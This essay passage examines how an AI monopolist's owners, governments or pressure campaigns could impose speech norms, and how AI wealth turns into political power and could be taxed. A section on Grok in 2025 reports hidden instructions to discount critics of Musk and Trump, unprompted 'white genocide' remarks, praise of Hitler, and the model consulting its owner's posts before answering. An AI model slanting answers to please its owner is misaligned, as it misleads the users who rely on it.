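Alchian and Kessel had a different explanation for why monopolists seem to indulge themselves more than other firms. Many monopolies depend on the state's protection, and their "cardinal sin" is to be too profitable. Suppose a regulator caps the monopolist's profit at $60 billion when it could make $100 billion. A norm that costs the company $3 billion then costs its owner nothing, because the company earns $60 billion either way. The same is true of any indulgence that costs up to $40 billion. Alchian and Kessel had in mind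 things like lavish offices and pleasant colleagues, but their argument also applies to a norm about speech.

This is a problem for case 3, where the government might limit OpenAnthropic's profits in return for its licence. The limit would protect customers from high prices, but it would also remove the owner's financial reason to leave Blorple alone. Alchian and Kessel thought even an unregulated company would behave this way if it feared high profits would provoke the government. A profit tax is milder than a cap, but it too reduces what the owner loses when profit falls.

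### Evidence from media companies

Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, looked for signs of such tastes in the ownership of 511 large American corporations. They expected to find large controlling shareholders in professional sports and the mass media, where an owner might accept lower profits for the personal satisfaction of winning the World Series or believing they were influencing public opinion. Whether a company belonged to one of these industries did help to explain how concentrated its ownership was.

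They also gave examples of share prices rising after dominant owners died. Disney's rose by 25% after the death of Walt Disney, who had kept many of the company's films off television. Shares in Gulf and Western rose by 42%, and those in Chock Full O'Nuts by 22%, after the deaths of men who had used those companies to hold large investments in stocks and property. Investors apparently thought the owners' preferences had been costing them money. But these are only three cases, and none involved an owner's politics. Demsetz and Lehn called personal satisfaction a more speculative explanation of ownership than the size of a company or the need to monitor its managers.

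In *Rethinking Private Benefits of Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), James An of Stanford Law School questions whether media companies naturally attract controlling owners. He points out that many large American publishers, broadcasters and film studios had no controlling shareholder between the Second World War and the 1980s. He thinks laws and economic conditions affect how much owners gain from control. If he is right, an AI monopolist won't necessarily have an owner with strong opinions and the votes to act on them. *Family Control of Firms and Industries* finds that families are more likely to keep control of a company that gives them personal satisfaction and has two classes of stock. It also finds that families keep control when doing so helps the company compete, so family control alone is poor evidence that owners are giving up profit to satisfy their preferences.

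A company may also impose norms to keep its staff. If the researchers it most needs would resign rather than help with Blorple projects, refusing the projects may be cheaper than replacing the researchers. Competition wouldn't necessarily remove this motive, because rivals need the same people. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes a few thousand researchers, mostly trained at the same institutions, who move between the leading AI companies. Becker expected prejudice to survive competition for a similar reason when it came from customers. Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker saw the scourge of discrimination* (2015) explains that an unprejudiced employer might still discriminate to please them.

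### Governments that want silence

An owner with no interest in norms might impose one as a favour to someone else. Besley and Prat (2005), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, model how a government can control the news without censoring it, which they call *media capture*. In the model, *n* news outlets learn something damaging about a politician. The outlets that report it earn a total of *a* from the extra audience, split equally among them. Staying in office is worth *r* to the politician, who can offer each outlet money or favours to keep quiet. Laws and courts make such deals difficult, so the politician must spend *τ* dollars to give an outlet a benefit worth one dollar.

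The politician has to silence every outlet, because one report is enough to inform the voters. This gives each outlet a strong bargaining position. If all the others have agreed to keep quiet, the last one could have the story to itself and earn *a*. Each must therefore receive as much as it would earn as the only outlet with the news. Silencing all of them costs *n·τ·a*, and the politician will pay if

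n·τ·a < r.

Suppose staying in office is worth $900 million to the politician, the story would earn a single outlet $200 million, and *τ* is 1.5. Silencing each outlet then costs $300 million. The politician can afford to silence one or two, but silencing three would use up the whole $900 million, so with three or more outlets the public gets the news.

The favours can be policies or contracts instead of cash. Besley and Prat mention the Fiat group, which until 2003 controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers and could benefit from limits on imports of Asian cars. A government could offer an AI company contracts or export permits, or in case 3 the renewal of its monopoly. It can also set conditions on the AI it buys. The Argument cites a 2025 White House order against "woke AI" in the US federal government. A company that changed its model to win government contracts might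 find it easiest to sell the same model to everyone else.

In Besley and Prat's model, a very profitable outlet should be expensive to capture, and an AI monopolist would be very profitable. But the cost of capturing it depends on how much it would lose by keeping quiet about one subject, which might be very little if its customers can't leave. Newspapers could still report the story even if the only AI company kept quiet. The model also assumes that the politician pays each outlet separately, but a politician who threatens a whole industry with a new law can put pressure on every company at once.

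### Hollywood's Production Code

American film studios faced a threat of this kind for decades. The Supreme Court ruled in 1915 that showing films was a business and that the constitutional protection of free speech did not cover it. Several states and many cities set up boards that cut scenes or banned whole films. In 1922 the studios founded a trade association under Will Hays, a former postmaster general, partly to head off more censorship. In 1930 they adopted the Production Code, which a Catholic publisher, Martin Quigley, and a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord, had drafted. The Code required films to uphold the sanctity of marriage and prohibited ridicule of religion, depictions of homosexuality and romance between black and white people.

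At first the studios often ignored the Code, because daring films sold tickets during the Depression. Then Catholic bishops organised the Legion of Decency, and millions of people pledged to avoid indecent films. In 1934 the studios gave an office under Joseph Breen the power to review scripts and finished films, and agreed to fine any member $25,000 for releasing a film without the office's seal. The five largest studios also controlled most of the best cinemas in the big cities, so a film without a seal had few profitable places to play.

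The studios' earlier films show that they were willing to sell more daring films than the Code allowed. They enforced the Code because they expected a national boycott and more state censorship to cost them more than the Code would. A studio that adopted the Code alone would have lost part of its audience, but because all the large studios adopted it together, people who wanted other films could hardly find them elsewhere. An AI monopolist could impose norms in the same way without persuading any rivals to join.

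The Code weakened as these conditions changed. In 1948 the Supreme Court's Paramount ruling led the big studios to split from their cinemas, and in 1952 the Court extended free-speech protection to films. A year later United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without a seal, and it made money. The studios replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968, 34 years after they began enforcing it seriously.

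### Card networks and adult games

In 2025 a much smaller campaign got results within days. In July Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women, published an open letter asking payment companies including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal to stop processing payments for shops that sold games about rape and incest. Valve, which owns Steam, the largest shop for computer games, soon banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors or of the card networks, and removed many adult games. Itch.io, a site popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search. Its founder said the site had to act quickly to avoid losing its ability to take payments.

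Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had not dealt with it directly, but that the payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage Mastercard's brand. Both accounts may be true, in which case the rule passed through several companies, and a developer whose game had disappeared couldn't easily find out who had made the decision or whom to ask for a review.

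The card networks could have done all this without anyone there having an opinion about games. Suppose adult games bring a network $1 million a year in fees, and there is a 1% chance each year that they cause a scandal costing $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so the network is better off without them. A site that sells only adult games would decide differently, but it can't do without card payments. Most subjects would matter as little to an AI monopolist with $100 billion in profit, so it might give up Blorple projects to avoid a week of bad headlines.

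Pressure can also loosen restrictions. After the games disappeared, players flooded the payment companies with complaints, and within about a week itch.io began to restore free adult games. A monopolist that responded to complaints could become more or less restrictive, depending on which side was better organised. That would put someone who wants help with one unpopular book at a disadvantage, because such a person seldom has an organised group behind them.

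### One rule for every country

Companies also have to spend money writing, testing and monitoring their rules. Suppose an AI company has strict rules for one country, and maintaining a looser set for a second country would cost $40 million a year. If the company has rivals, it might lose $200 million in sales by applying the strict rules in both countries, so it pays for the second set. A monopolist might lose only $10 million, because most customers who dislike the strict rules would stay anyway, so it comes out $30 million ahead by applying them everywhere. The second country then gets the first country's norms, though neither the company's owner nor anyone in the second country wanted that.

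Companies often follow European Union rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Hollywood had a similar reason to want a single code, since cutting a different version of a film for each state was expensive. In the Oversight Board's test, Gemini refused to make a flyer against the King of Thailand. That would be consistent with Google applying one cautious rule everywhere, though the refusal may not have come from a rule at all.

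This motive may weaken as AI improves. A company can change a model's behaviour for one country with a few lines of hidden instructions, and it can use other models to do much of the testing. It can't as easily stop an answer that is acceptable in one country from causing outrage in another. Stratechery's article, written after Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, argues that no single answer can please everyone, and that customers who disagree with a model's morals have a strong incentive to go elsewhere. That gives a company with rivals a reason to offer more than one set of rules.

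### Grok's instructions in 2025

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a slant in a model's answers reflects the owner's wishes or a mistake by staff. There is better evidence for xAI's Grok than for most models, because Elon Musk often posts his opinions and the company has explained several changes to Grok.

In February 2025 users found that Grok had hidden instructions to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had made the change without asking. The company removed the instruction. On May 14 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Musk, who was born there, had often posted about violence against white farmers. xAI said that someone had changed the instructions early that morning without authorisation. It promised to publish the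 instructions and review future changes more carefully.

In July the company openly changed Grok's politics by instructing it to be more "politically incorrect", which led the model to praise Hitler. The Argument reports that the new instructions also told Grok to treat opinions from the media as biased. xAI apologised for the posts about Hitler and blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours. It said this code had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it replied to and not to worry about offending people, so Grok had repeated the views of extremist users.

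If these slants were all honest mistakes, each should have been as likely to annoy Musk as to please him, and the chance of all three pleasing him would be one in eight. All three did go in his direction, at least before the July one went too far. This is suggestive, but three cases are very few, and journalists may have been more interested in slants that matched Musk's views.

xAI's account also doesn't rule out the owner's influence, because an employee may try to please the owner without an order. Even the model may do so. Also in July, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that the model knew which company had made it and was looking for that company's opinion, and then changed the instructions to prevent this. The most plausible reading is that the move away from "political correctness" was deliberate and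 that the praise of Hitler was an error made while carrying it out.

Musk didn't get quite what he wanted either. The Argument reports that Grok 4 still scored as left-leaning, slightly more so than Claude in one analysis. The New York Times found that Grok's answers had moved right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. The Argument attributes the left lean to the text that models learn from, and suggests that a sustained effort costing a few hundred million dollars might overcome it. That would be a large sum for a company with many rivals, but less than 1% of the yearly profit of a monopolist making $100 billion. An owner with a 15% stake would pay less than a sixth of the cost.

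It isn't clear how much the episode cost xAI. The company had strong competitors and reversed many of the changes, which is how competition ought to work. But six days after the posts about Hitler, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for three of its rivals.

### What competition does to these motives

Competition limits how far an owner can act on personal tastes, mainly by taking away the profit that pays for them. This takes time if the owner is rich enough to cover the losses, or if investors are still funding the company in the hope of later profits.

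Newspapers provide some evidence about how often owners indulge such tastes. In a 2010 study of American dailies, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured slant by counting phrases that one party's politicians used more than the other's, such as "death tax" for the estate tax. Readers' political preferences explained about a fifth of the differences between papers, and who owned the paper explained far less. Most American cities had only one daily paper by then, so these owners had more freedom than most to impose their own views, but they seem to have followed their readers instead. However, readers could cancel a newspaper and watch television, while people who need an AI model for their work might have no such choice.

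Some owners seem willing to lose customers. Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain found in 2019 that local television stations bought by the Sinclair Broadcast Group moved their news to the right and covered more national politics, even though this slightly reduced their audience. Most owners may care more about profit than about their customers' opinions, but a monopoly has only one controlling owner or group, so the average owner is a poor guide to what it will do.

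Gentzkow and Shapiro argued in a 2008 review that competition works best against supply-side bias, such as bias from an owner's politics or government pressure, and less reliably when customers want the bias. In their earlier model, readers trust reports that agree with what they already believe, so even a newspaper with no politics has reason to slant its stories toward those beliefs. Competition helps if readers soon learn the truth, because a rival can then expose a false report. It helps less on questions that no event will settle, such as whether divorce is a sin. Competing AI companies might therefore sell a religious model to some people and a secular one to others. The publisher would get its book edited, but fewer people might use a model that challenged their views.

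Competition protects against outside pressure when a government or campaign has to win over each company separately, as in Besley and Prat's model. It protects much less when all the companies depend on the same cinemas, card networks or cloud providers, because campaigners can pressure those instead. The practice of applying one strict rule everywhere should be the easiest for competition to end. A rival needs only to offer the second country the looser rules it wants, and the first company will lose more money from departing customers than it would have spent on a second set of rules.

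## How AI wealth turns into political power

To impose norms through a monopoly, an owner also has to keep the monopoly. Premise 5 of the argument is that the company's wealth would help by buying enough influence over governments to hold off rivals and hostile laws. People who argue this way often treat wealth and power as the same thing, though a company or person can have one without the other.

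### Income, wealth, market power and political power

*Income* is what a person or company receives over a period, such as a year. *Wealth* is the value of what they own at a given moment, minus their debts. *Market power* is a firm's hold over its customers. *Political power* is the ability to change what a government does or to stop it from acting.

A surgeon who earns $800,000 a year and spends it all has a high income but no wealth. Someone who inherits a $300 million painting is wealthy, but the painting provides no income until they sell it. The only vet on a remote island has market power, but may have so few patients that she earns less than a vet in a city. The chair of a legislative committee can live on a public salary and still have the political power to decide whether a bill on AI gets a vote.

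### How AI could concentrate wealth

Suppose an insurer pays 100 clerks $50,000 each, or $5 million a year, and an AI model can do the same work for $1 million. The clerks lose $5 million, and the insurer saves $4 million. If other insurers buy the same model, the insurers will undercut each other until most of the saving reaches their customers. If the insurer has few rivals, its shareholders keep the saving. If only one company sells a good enough model, that company can raise its price towards $5 million and take most of the saving. Economists call this income a *rent*, meaning income above what would keep a firm or resource in its present use.

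In all but the first of these outcomes, money moves from wages to profits. The clerks probably get little of it back as investors, because the richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes how the rent could grow over time. Once the insurer has dismissed its clerks and rebuilt its work around the model, it can't easily go back. If hiring and training new clerks would cost $3 million, the AI company could charge almost $8 million the following year without making it worthwhile for the insurer to return to clerks. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Carvalho expects it to affect accounting, customer support and consulting early on. The hold-up problem requires a single supplier, or several that act together, because otherwise the insurer would switch to another model.

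### What the leading companies are worth

A private funding round valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Another valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and in November it began selling shares to the public at $83 each, which made it worth about $1.5 trillion. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), and seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its own offering in June. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so its valuation is based on the price its latest private investors agreed to pay.

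Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. That is far less than the fortunes "well into the trillions" that Dario Amodei, one of the seven, has warned about. For any of them to have $1 trillion, the company would have to be worth about $75 trillion, or two-thirds of the world's current annual output. An owner with a much larger stake, such as Elon Musk in SpaceX, would reach $1 trillion far sooner.

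Most of this wealth depends on expected future profits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. At that rate, the company would need about 190 years to generate cash equal to its valuation. If investors stopped expecting much higher profits, most of the founders' wealth could disappear within weeks, but any law the founders had helped to pass would remain in force.

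### Votes without shares

Owners usually lose control of a company as they sell or give away their shares, but Anthropic's founders have set up its stock so that they keep control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy. A single Class F share, which the founders own together, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no right to profits. Anthropic warned investors that holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

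Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Keeping that promise would greatly reduce their wealth, but they would still hold 50.1% of the vote.

Giving away shares would also reduce what the founders lose by imposing a norm. Together they own about a tenth of the company, so a norm that cost it $3 billion a year would cost them about $300 million. If they gave away 80% of their shares, it would cost them about $60 million. They may care about the charities that would bear some of the rest. Those charities could also give the donors influence, because people who hope for grants have a reason not to criticise the donors. Anthropic's new charitable fund, together with staff pledges and company matches, could provide $156 billion,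 roughly twice the endowment of the Gates Foundation.

The founders face some checks. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A separate trust, whose members include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, elects a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely.

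Investors have had little reason to refuse such terms. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Good returns may be evidence that founders run their companies well, but not that they will refrain from interfering with customers' speech.

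### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

Much of the AI industry's campaign money goes through *super PACs*, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominate this spending. Leading the Future supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

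AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods they copied, spent about $170 million. Some of the most expensive contests went like this:

| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House primary | AI groups: about $15 million for Alex Bores, over $8.1 million against | Bores lost |
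| South Carolina Senate | AI groups: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Ohio Senate | Crypto groups: $64 million against Sherrod Brown | Brown won |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety, and Leading the Future wanted to keep him out of Congress. He lost, but to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the group did not get a friendlier candidate.

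After that primary, the networks grew more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in primary spending and found that by late October only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Voters were turning against data centres, and on election day they rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

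The groups' own success rates are a poor measure of the effect of their money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that crypto groups give small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The effect of the money can't be measured even from the competitive races, because a losing candidate might have done worse without it. White thinks much of such a group's influence comes from legislators' fear that it will spend against them, and Brown's victory probably reduced that fear.

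AI money could still buy a lot of political influence, because the industry has spent very little of it so far. The $79 million is less than half of one percent of the value of one Anthropic founder's shares. Spending more could also be profitable. In case 3, a government licence would raise a company's yearly profit from $2 billion to $100 billion. Spending $79 million would then pay for itself within a year, on average, if it raised the chance of getting the licence by one-tenth of a percentage point.

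Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026) quotes a campaigner who fears that share offerings will give the AI industry "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable." But only about $2 billion of Anthropic's public offering went to existing shareholders. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company received the rest and has committed $417 billion to future leases of computing and infrastructure. The bigger change is that founders and staff can sell their shares much more easily later.

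AI companies were also competing with each other during the 2026 elections. Public First's money offset Leading the Future's, and exceeded it in Bores's race. A monopolist would have no other AI company funding the opposite side. Voters might also find it harder to trace the money. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. A watchdog has alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

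### Lobbying and the media

Lobbyists can influence the details of a law that few voters will read about, but they are less effective when the public is paying attention. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. Five months later, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what it wanted.

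Carvalho thinks governments may exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy and intellectual property even without much lobbying, because governments fear falling behind China and need economic growth to pay for pensions and healthcare. If so, counting lobbyists will exaggerate how much influence the companies have bought, since governments would have granted some of the exemptions anyway.

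Researchers disagree about how closely governments follow the wishes of the rich in general. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that when rich and middle-income Americans want different policies, policy follows the preferences of the rich. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in 2017 that the two groups agree on about nine proposals in ten, and that the rich get their way on only 53% of the rest. We can't infer much from either result about a single company that wants one particular law.

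Some owners also buy influence over the news. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for $44 billion. In 2024 Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post, stopped the paper from endorsing a presidential candidate, and about 250,000 subscribers cancelled, as they had other newspapers to read. An AI monopolist might have similar influence without owning a newspaper, because legislators' staff would be using its model to summarise bills and answer letters. The eight-week trial of hidden persuasion suggests that the model would change few opinions about a familiar subject, but a summary that omits a clause can mislead a busy reader who has no opinion yet.

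### Governments that depend on the company

A company can have power over a government without paying or lobbying it, if the government can't do without its services. Carvalho imagines AI companies withdrawing their models from a country, the equivalent of a national strike. They could also cut off firms they dislike, or give them worse help, and those firms might be unable to prove it.

Carvalho also describes a slower way for the government to become dependent on AI companies. Taxes on wages and other personal income supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If AI replaced many workers, this revenue would fall just as more people needed support, and the government would have to raise more from corporations and capital. He expects it to "strike a deal" with the AI companies, which would then gain a say in what it pays for. But a government can tax companies without their consent,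 so to gain that say they would have to threaten something, such as moving abroad or withholding their models. The threat to move is weaker if their data centres and customers are in the country.

For now, governments have plenty of power over AI companies. In 2026, the US Department of War, one of Anthropic's customers, designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on the military use of its models. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion, but it still needed a court to protect it. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

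The department could take that step because other companies sold comparable models. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, as OpenAnthropic is in cases 2 and 3, the department would have cut itself off from such models. Market power can therefore become political power without anyone having to spend a fortune. In case 3 the government could threaten to revoke the licence, but it would have to be willing to go without advanced AI until somebody else could build it.

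### Thin margins and falling inequality

Goldstein and Salib, who expect competition to last, describe how the companies could automate a large part of the economy without making their owners especially rich. In their scenario, the world economy grows by about 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies take in $10 trillion each, about 15 times what Walmart or Amazon does now. Because competition keeps their margins at 1%, each makes a profit of $100 billion:

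4 × $10 trillion × 0.01 = $400 billion, or 0.06% of the world economy.

With a margin of 30%, like those of today's most profitable technology companies, the same sales would yield $12 trillion in profit, or 1.8% of the world economy. Nearly $12 trillion more a year would go to shareholders rather than customers. Goldstein and Salib think wealth inequality might even fall if margins are thin, though they warn that another company in the supply chain, such as a chip manufacturer, could take the gains instead. They offer the scenario as one plausible outcome among many.

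They also concede that the companies in it would be "immensely powerful". A company that does 1.5% of the world's work would matter to every government even if its owners had modest fortunes. But unless all four companies acted together, none could easily threaten to withdraw its services, because the other three would be eager to replace it.

Carvalho doesn't rule out such competition. He calls his scenario a tail risk, and he thought it had become less likely after DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a capable model could be cheap. But he says cheap models might not prevent it, because large profits could go to the companies that build applications on top of them, or a government could restrict who may develop advanced AI on national security grounds. Such a restriction would lead to something like case 3.

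His gravest worry could come true without a monopoly, even in a perfectly competitive market. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared strikes and riots. They needed workers to run the factories, and healthy, educated workers were worth more to them. If AI and robots can do the work, strikes no longer threaten anyone, and elites lose a reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income. But AI would have to replace nearly all human work, and people could still vote when that began.

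Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that if AI had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, strongly progressive taxes and robust antitrust policy would probably have limited the damage. Instead, it has arrived when, in his view, American wealth is more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He sees this concentration as both a cause and an effect of policies that favour the rich, such as low taxes on capital. He allows that AI might provoke a backlash against oligarchy, and the 2026 elections look a little like one.

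His comparison is more convincing for wealth than for speech. Incomes were unusually equal throughout the 1950s and for most of the 1960s, but a few Hollywood studios still decided what nearly everyone could see at the cinema by enforcing the Production Code. Reducing inequality might make it harder for an AI company to buy political protection, but it wouldn't by itself stop the company from imposing norms.

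### Telling the forecasts apart

The clearest evidence would be the leading companies' profit margins after research costs. If these stay near 30% for several years while good open-weight models remain available, Goldstein and Salib are wrong that competition will drive profits down. If margins fall towards those of a grocery store, the huge fortunes Carvalho expects won't come from selling models.

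Investors are betting against thin margins. If Anthropic made a profit of $100 billion in 2045 and were valued at 20 times that, it would be worth $2 trillion. Somebody who bought shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation would have gained about 1.5% a year before dividends, which is less than a savings account often pays. Investors may be wrong, as they were about many internet companies in 1999, but they wouldn't knowingly pay this price if they expected the scenario that Goldstein and Salib describe.

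High profit margins at AI companies wouldn't prove that wages are turning into profits, because those companies might be taking business from other firms. To find out, researchers would have to track labour's share of national income and check whether prices fall in the industries that use AI most. To test Krugman's argument, they would have to compare countries. If AI raises inequality as much in Denmark, where taxes are high, as in the United States, existing oligarchy matters less than he thinks.

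Political power is harder to measure than wealth. The best test would be an issue on which the AI companies agree with each other and most voters disagree with them. If a series of laws on that issue favoured the companies, that would be good evidence that their wealth buys influence. The 2026 elections weren't such a test, because the companies' money went to both sides.

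## What taxes can and cannot do about an AI monopolist

If a monopoly on AI makes its owner too rich and powerful, a government could tax it. In 2026, members of the US Congress introduced several bills to tax AI companies. A well-designed tax could take a large part of a monopolist's profit without raising the price of its product. But it would do little for the publisher whose book about divorce the company won't edit, and it might reduce the money the owner loses by refusing the book.

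### Why a tax on rent need not raise prices

A government can tax economic rent, the income beyond what it takes to keep a firm open, without driving the firm out of business. If a café owner would keep her café open for $50,000 a year and she makes $80,000, her rent is $30,000, and she would still stay open after paying a $20,000 tax on it. This is why Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour taxing rents heavily where governments can identify them, including monopoly rents.

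Suppose OpenAnthropic is the only supplier of AI, and each unit it sells (a unit might be ten million tokens) costs it $20. It can sell Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, so every dollar it adds to the price loses it one sale. Its profit is

(P − 20) × Q = (80 − Q) × Q.

The company's profit is largest when Q is 40. It charges $60 and makes $40 on each unit, or $1,600 in all. Competing firms would have undercut each other until the price reached $20 and customers bought 80 units.

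A 50% profit tax takes half of whatever the company earns. Half of the profit is largest at the same price as the whole profit, so the company still charges $60. A token tax works differently. If the government charges $10 on each unit, the company's cost per unit rises from $20 to $30, and its best price rises too:

| | No tax | 50% profit tax | Token tax of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $60 | $60 | $65 |
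| Units sold | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | $800 | $350 |
| Profit after tax | $1,600 | $800 | $1,225 |

The token tax costs the company $375. It also costs customers about $188, mostly because they pay $5 more for each of the 35 units they still buy. Together they lose about $563, and the government collects $350. A profit tax of 22% would have raised about the same amount without changing the price, and the company would have kept slightly more than it does under the token tax.

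Neither tax brings the price close to $20. Customers still go without the 40 additional units they would have bought at prices that covered the cost of supplying them.

The example also leaves out the cost of building the model. Suppose OpenAnthropic first had to spend $700 on research that had a 50% chance of failing. It went ahead because its expected return, half of $1,600, was $800. If it had known that the government would take half of the $1,600 without deducting the research cost, it would have expected only $400 and never started. Most of the $1,600 was therefore not rent when the company made its decision. Korinek and Lockwood call this kind of profit a *quasi-rent*, because it looks like rent only after the research has succeeded.

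In theory, a cash-flow tax solves this. The company deducts everything it invests immediately, and the government pays it money when a project fails. With a 50% rate, the government bears half of the $700 and takes half of the $1,600 if the project succeeds. The company's expected gain falls from $100 to $50 but is still positive, so the company still invests. Korinek and Lockwood warn that governments find it hard to treat losses as generously as profits. Voters may also object to the government paying AI companies whose projects fail.

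The licence in case 3 would be easier to tax. Much of OpenAnthropic's profit there would come from the government shutting out rivals, and investors didn't need that profit to make the research worthwhile.

### Two stages, and what to tax in each

Korinek and Lockwood look beyond monopoly to an economy in which machines can do nearly all paid work. They divide the change into two stages.

In the first, wages become a small part of national income, but people still do most of the consumption. The government can't raise much by taxing wages, so it taxes what people buy instead. A steady consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. If the consumption tax is 25% of the price before tax, somebody with $100 can buy goods that used to cost $80, just as if the government had taken 20% of their wages and savings. Unlike a tax on the ordinary return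 from investment, a steady consumption tax doesn't penalise people for saving.

In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and put the proceeds into more machines, so little is spent on goods for people. Korinek and Lockwood suggest this could happen if a few owners had more money than they could ever want to spend. A consumption tax would miss most of such an owner's wealth. The government would then have to tax the capital itself, and decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If people are less willing to postpone consumption and the AI economy grows fast, the best rate is about 11%.

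These stages lead them to different verdicts on the popular proposals:

| Proposal | What it does | Verdict of Korinek and Lockwood |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Taxes owning or operating robots | Mainly for stage 2, since it discourages useful investment before then |
| Compute tax | Taxes computing hardware | The same |
| Token tax | Taxes AI output | Suits stage 1, if only final consumers pay |
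| Public wealth fund | Holds shares in AI companies for the public | Worth starting before stage 1 |
| Windfall clause | Commits a company to share exceptional profits | Worth starting before stage 1 |

A token tax that only consumers paid would exempt the religious publisher when it uses AI to edit a book, but not a reader who asks a chatbot about the book at home. The exemption would keep the tax from pushing businesses back to more expensive ways of working. Korinek and Lockwood accept one reason for taxing businesses' use of AI, to steer inventors towards tools that help workers rather than replace them. They think this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

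The paper's verdict on token taxes is less convincing if there is a monopolist, because its formal analysis of consumption taxes assumes that companies earn a normal competitive return. OpenAnthropic has already cut sales from 80 units to 40, and a token tax cuts them by another five. A compute tax could be worse still, because it raises the amount a second company has to spend before it can compete.

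A *windfall clause* is a company's voluntary promise to give away part of any extraordinary profit. If OpenAnthropic promised half of its profit above $1,000, it would owe $300 in the worked example. It would still charge $60, because the promise acts like a profit tax. The company chooses the threshold and the recipients, so the public gets money without having a say. Anthropic's founders have made a similar personal promise to give away 80% of their shares.

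### A model of a whole economy with one AI company

The worked example leaves out AI's effect on wages. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, July 2026) models both a monopolist and the workers it affects.

The monopoly version has two kinds of worker, called translators and engineers here. Engineers can either build AI or do other jobs. AI is a perfect substitute for translators, so as long as firms use both, a translator can't earn more than the price of the AI that does the same work. Everybody works a fixed amount, and the firms that buy AI compete with each other. The monopolist takes into account how its prices and hiring will change wages throughout the economy.

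An AI monopolist makes less AI than competing firms would. As a result, translators' wages fall more slowly, engineers' wages rise more slowly, and the economy produces less.

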